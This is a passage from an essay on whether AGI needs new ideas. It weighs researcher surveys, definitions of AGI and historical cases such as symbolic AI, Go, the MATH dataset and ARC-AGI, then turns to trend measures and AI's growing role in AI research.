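Incentives may matter less than where researchers choose to work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, pointed out to Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join companies that use them. Surveys would then find mostly doubters at universities and mostly believers at AI companies, even if everyone answered honestly. AI Impacts acknowledges that its sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues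 where it looks for researchers.

This could bias the results in either direction. Company researchers may be too optimistic, but they also see new models months before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for their own use. If that happens, university researchers will be judging the methods by models that are no longer the best.

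Field and colleagues also found more agreement about the near future than public arguments suggest. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding, then mathematics, and eventually AI research itself, moving from an assistant to a developer that works on its own. Their predictions diverged only after that point, so they could agree about the next few steps while disagreeing about whether those steps lead to AGI. The 25 researchers were not a random sample, and 20 of them considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so they may have taken the prospect more seriously than most other AI researchers.

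### When people mean different things by AGI

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions of AGI. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, Brockman describes an AGI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven ability. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. By the definition used here, such an agent is well short of AGI.

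The standard for AGI can also rise as AI improves. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead development of Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that if he had seen them seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. He now thinks they still need to learn from experience and make real breakthroughs to qualify. Someone whose definition changes in this way can say for years that AGI is five years away and needs a new idea, even if AI gains each ability they originally required by the date they predicted.

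Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates. But definitions could make views about methods appear to affect dates more than they do, because under a stricter definition, scaling is less likely to be enough and AGI is likely to take longer.

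Suppose half of researchers define AGI loosely and expect it in 2030, and the other half define it strictly and expect it in 2045. Suppose also that 20% of the first group and 80% of the second think AGI needs a new idea. Within each group, those who think so give the same date as those who don't. But across both groups, the average date is 2042 for those who think a new idea is needed and 2033 for the rest. A survey that didn't define AGI would show a nine-year difference, even though researchers' views about methods had no effect on their dates.

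Cybernews avoided most of this problem by giving everyone the same definition. If it published the dates separately for the researchers who thought a breakthrough was necessary and those who didn't, we could measure the difference directly. With about 50 people in each group, though, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

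## What followed when AI researchers said new ideas were needed

About half of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Researchers used to say much the same about narrower tasks that AI has since mastered, such as playing Go and solving competition mathematics. We can check whether those tasks needed a new idea and, if so, how long that idea took to arrive. AI's founders, by contrast, were confident that they already had the right method.

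### The early confidence in symbolic AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon told the Operations Research Society of America that machines could already think, learn and create. He and Allen Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic by manipulating symbols. In their published lecture, quoted in *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), they forecast that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

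Some of Simon's forecasts were specific enough to check. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them, which has still not happened. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* lists two bolder forecasts from the 1960s. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation.

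Most leading researchers shared their confidence in symbolic methods. A program would search for a chain of steps that led to a solution, using rules of thumb to decide which steps to try. This worked well on logic and puzzles. But everyday problems require a huge amount of background knowledge, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. With 10 choices at each step, there are 10^20 chains of 20 steps.

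Not everyone shared this confidence. Rosenblatt was already working on the perceptron, and psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized Simon's lecture. Still, this was about as close as AI has come to an agreed path, and AGI was at least sixty years away. The episode is a good reason to distrust short forecasts based on confidence in a method. It doesn't support the idea that disagreement means a long wait, because the people who were most wrong belonged to the majority.

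Lists like this one include only the failures, so they make past forecasters look worse than they were. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history of AI forecasts partly because people often cite earlier hype as a reason to discount today's predictions. Armstrong and Sotala used a fairer sample, a database of 95 forecasts, but the experts in it contradicted one another, and their forecasts resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

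### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Chess programs look ahead through possible moves and score the resulting positions, largely by adding up the values of the pieces. This method works badly in Go, where a player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and a stone's value depends on all the others. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, thought a program would have to play like a smart person.

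The next big improvement in computer Go came around 2005, when researchers began to evaluate moves by having the program finish the game many times with random moves, which is nothing like how a person plays. If random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first is probably better. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* reports that a program of this kind, Fuego, beat one of the world's top players on a small board in 2009. Jonathan Schaeffer, a co-author of the article, had once thought that no computer would beat Go's grand masters in his lifetime, but by 2014 he considered it plausible that one soon would.

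But progress had slowed by then. Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone could beat a top professional only with a four-stone head start. When a reporter asked him in 2014 how long it would take to win without one, he guessed ten years, but added that he did not like to make predictions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 the following March. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that one kind of neural network suggested moves and another estimated who was winning. They trained the networks on human games and then on games the program played against itself. Even without looking ahead, the networks played as well as the best programs that chose moves by simulating random games.

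Coulom was right that the existing programs were not good enough, but neural networks, self-play and tree search were all known in 2014. The missing idea was a good way to combine them, and researchers found it in less than two years instead of ten.

More computing power also helped a great deal. Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program he could find. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength also used in chess, from about 2200 to well over 3000. A gap of 800 points means the stronger player should win about 99% of games. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was perhaps only slightly better than its rivals. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program.

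Silver and his co-authors wrote that people had thought the achievement was at least a decade away. Brundage replied that nobody had surveyed the experts properly. In 2015 he had asked one of them, Michael Bowling, who said it would take five years at most.

Mastering Go turned out to mean less for general intelligence than people had expected. The journalist who interviewed Hut in 1997 had thought that defeating a human champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. In a follow-up article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016, he no longer thought so. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not play even a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples to learn patterns that people seem to learn from a few. Critics had been too pessimistic about Go partly because they overestimated how much general intelligence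 it required.

### The MATH dataset

In March 2021 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, introduced a test of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The language models they tried got between 3.0% and 6.9% right. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist got 90%.

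Larger models were barely better than smaller ones. If the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% accuracy, more than 10^23 times as many as GPT-3. Hendrycks and his co-authors concluded that large gains at a practical cost would require "new algorithmic advancements".

One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, then paid for a forecasting contest. In the summer of 2021, professional forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic about 2025. But *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the best score by June 2022 was 50.3%. Another group of forecasters, whom he had chosen for their good record, had given only about a 25% chance of a score that high by 2026.

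The record belonged to Minerva, a Google model that Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took an existing LLM, PaLM, and trained it further on web pages and research papers containing mathematics. They prompted it with worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. Finally, they had it answer each problem many times and kept the most common answer, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. These are the scores for three sizes of model:

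| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| With mathematical training | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Also choosing the most common answer | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

Scaling up PaLM would not have been enough by itself. The smallest model with mathematical training did better than the largest without it. But size also mattered, since the largest model scored about twice as high as the smallest when both had the other improvements.

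Whether Minerva counts as a new idea is debatable, because the network was still a transformer that predicted text. Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried having models write out a solution before answering, and found that it lowered the models' scores. A year later it was a standard way to raise scores, probably because models had become large enough to use it well. A method that fails on today's models may therefore work on better ones.

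The best score on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt had made his own forecast this time, and it was slightly too high (*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, 2023). He thinks the gain came from a larger model, more training data and practice on step-by-step solutions. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) had asked forecasters to predict the best score by 2025. That score turned out to be 94.8%, which OpenAI had reported for o1, the first of its reasoning models. Reasoning models were a bigger change of method than Minerva, and they came three and a half years after Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for such a change.

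Some of the later gains may not be real. Sarma and colleagues warn that researchers have found test questions in many models' training data, which lets a model remember answers instead of working them out.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI test to make memorised answers useless. Each puzzle in the first version, published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored only about 5%. When the ARC Prize, a competition based on the test, began in June 2024, its organisers wrote on its website that progress towards AGI had stalled and that "new ideas are needed".

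That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, but the test puzzles were new to it. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

Chollet was right that larger models trained in the old way would not solve the puzzles. The new idea was reinforcement learning on reasoning. OpenAI released an early version of o1 only three months after the competition began, so it must have been working on the idea already, though outsiders who thought the field was stuck didn't know it.

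ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored about 4% in its cheaper setting, but by December another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had passed 50%.

The third version of the ARC-AGI test, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the controls and the goal. People can solve all of them, while the best AI score at release was 0.5%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July.

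The ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with its provider adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game and controls how much of the earlier play the model can access. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The adapter uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text it can refer to while it plays.

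The 37-point gap is therefore not a gain over time. It suggests that much of what Astra lacked in the standard test was a good way to keep track of what had happened, which engineers could supply without changing how the model learns. The leading companies publish too little about their training for us to tell how much of the earlier rise came from scale, practice on similar games or a new idea. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

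### How long the new ideas took

The length of the wait in these cases depends on when you start counting. A computer beat a top Go player less than two years after Coulom guessed it would take ten, but nineteen years after Hut guessed it would take a hundred. Hut's estimate was much too long, but a prediction in 1997 that it would take a few years would also have been wrong. The first ARC-AGI was beaten six months after the prize competition began, but five years after Chollet introduced it.

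A task that seems to need a new idea can therefore stay out of reach for a few months, or for a decade or two. Making the existing system bigger was not enough in any of these cases. But the new ideas were less radical than many doubters expected, and most added to the leading method instead of replacing it.

These tests are also famous largely because AI beat them, much as flight and fission are famous because they proved experts wrong. Test makers usually aim just above what current systems can do, since a test on which every system scores zero for many years is little use for comparing them. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often approach the top score on leading tests in less than two years. Quick success is therefore more common on tests than across the full range of things AI can't do.

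### Where the doubters have done better

Household robots have developed much more slowly than researchers expected. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' forecasts from 2016 with what had happened by 2023. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best people by about mid-2021, and it could not. But they expected it to take until 2026 to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, and it did so in 2021. On household robots, the record supports the doubters, and the panellist who told Yudkowsky that AI would not soon put away the dishes gave a good answer.

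Robots have improved since then, and some can now tidy rooms they have never seen. But when 1X began taking orders for a home robot in October 2025, it planned for a person to remotely operate the robot for chores it had not learned. As of October 2026, there is no good public evidence of a robot that can do most of a household's chores unaided.

Waymo runs a commercial service without drivers, so people who said that computers would never drive safely in traffic were wrong, but those who said that computers could not learn to drive from as little practice as a teenager are still right. A teenager who takes 50 hours of lessons at an average of 30 miles per hour drives 1,500 miles, and Waymo's cars have driven more than 130,000 times as far. The comparison is a little unfair, since Waymo didn't need all those miles to learn, and a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects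 and people move.

Some evidence suggests that neural networks could learn from much less data. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski mentioned the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. By changing the design and repeating the text more during training, they got transformers to roughly the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This shows that some of the inefficiency in how models learn from data is avoidable, but GPT-2 was far less capable than people.

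Continual learning is also still an open problem in late 2026. Companies work around it by letting a model write notes and read them later, and Astra's 99.9% suggests that managing such notes well can help a lot within one task. It is less clear that notes can replace years of experience in a job, just as a new employee with their predecessor's notes is not as good as the predecessor.

Forecasters in Steinhardt's contest also predicted how well AI would recognise images altered slightly to fool it. Progress on this was somewhat slower than they expected, in the same year that the mathematics score was four times their forecast.

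The quick successes mostly involved tasks that a computer can attempt millions of times and mark automatically. A robot breaks things when it fails, and nobody can mark a year of learning on the job until the year is over. If this explains the difference, the remaining tasks will tend to take longer than Go or MATH did, but researchers could speed up progress by building better simulations of them.

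### Whether trends already include new methods

A forecaster may not need to know which new idea will produce the next advance. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would surpass people in four years. According to Brundage, he was off by one year. The method that succeeded did not exist in 2011, but the trend came partly from earlier changes of method, so in effect Yamashita assumed that researchers would keep finding new ones.

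Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at 10^35 parameters by extending a different kind of trend, in which models grew and the method stayed the same. That was a reasonable way to show that the method was inadequate, but a bad way to predict when somebody would solve the problems.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. It kept rising as companies introduced reasoning models and made whatever other changes they have made since. Demski argues that laboratories change methods when progress slows, which would explain the continued rise.

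New methods can also change the speed of progress, though. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8. Someone who had extended the line from GPT-4 at the earlier rate would have predicted about 154 for September 2026, which is 13 points too low, or nearly a year's progress at the newer rate. This is a fairly small error for a forecast over three and a half years, and much smaller than the errors about MATH, probably because an average over many tests changes more smoothly than any one of them.

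METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March lowered some recent figures by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months.

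METR's latest clear result, from the spring of 2026, is that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could do tasks of "at least 16 hours". METR considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months at Anthropic's rate or 22 months at the long-run rate. At either rate, AI would be able to do month-long tasks in 2027 or early 2028, a projection made without anyone specifying what method will do them.

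Benson-Tilsen replied by asking what justifies the extrapolation. Demski had begun with a simple version of the argument, in which GPT-2 wrote like a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 like a high-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that these models learned from human writing, so they might stop improving at about human level. Demski accepted that this defeated the simple version, and argued instead from the laboratories' record of changing methods.

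A trend also covers only the abilities that somebody measured. METR's tasks are mostly software work with results that are easy to score, and they don't include physical chores such as laundry. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on those tasks but scored only 0.5% on games that people can solve without instructions. Treating the time horizon as a measure of general ability would have led to badly wrong predictions about the games. But that weakness shrank a great deal within six months, so it would also have been a mistake to call it a fundamental obstacle.

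Another difficulty is that neither measure has a threshold for AGI. The Capabilities Index may well reach 180 or 200 on schedule, but nobody knows whether either score would mean an AI could do nearly all intellectual work. I think the trends are good evidence that the lack of an agreed method won't soon stop progress on measured tasks, but much weaker evidence about how far that progress has to go to reach AGI.

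### AI's part in the search for methods

AI itself may help find whatever is missing. In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic had reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and systems in May.

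The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to follow the intern with an automated researcher by March 2028.

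Suppose that all the work has to happen in sequence, and that the 26% Claude leads now takes no time at all. The other 74% takes as long as before, so research goes 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast, which is 35% faster rather than 26%. If AGI needs three ideas that used to take 7 years each on average, the chance of having all three within 10 years rises from 17% to about 30%. If the pace doubled, the most that Benson-Tilsen thought likely, the chance would rise to 54%.

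The true effect could be smaller, because the work Claude leads takes time and may be the work that matters least for finding new ideas. It could also be larger if researchers use the time they save to try more ideas at once, although they would need computing power to test them.

The companies' figures warrant some caution. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings in its index, and outsiders can't check which tasks the index includes. The share of code that AI writes is a particularly poor measure of progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not increase to match (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). AI companies may make better use of the extra code than other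 programmers do, but these results show that a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in software that people want.

Independent tests of AI's research ability are rare and small. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. But the outcome fits AI companies' own reports that AI is now very useful for carrying out research and much less dependable at deciding what is worth researching.

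If researchers already have plenty of promising proposals and lack only the time to test them, as Alexander assumes, AI that does the engineering could considerably shorten the wait for the missing ideas. If nobody has thought of the right idea yet, faster engineering helps much less. In a paper that Exame reported on in September 2026, more than 20 researchers wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate research projects of several months by mid-2028. Such projects would require AI to notice when an approach is failing and think of another, so they would be a much better test of whether it can help find an idea nobody has had yet.
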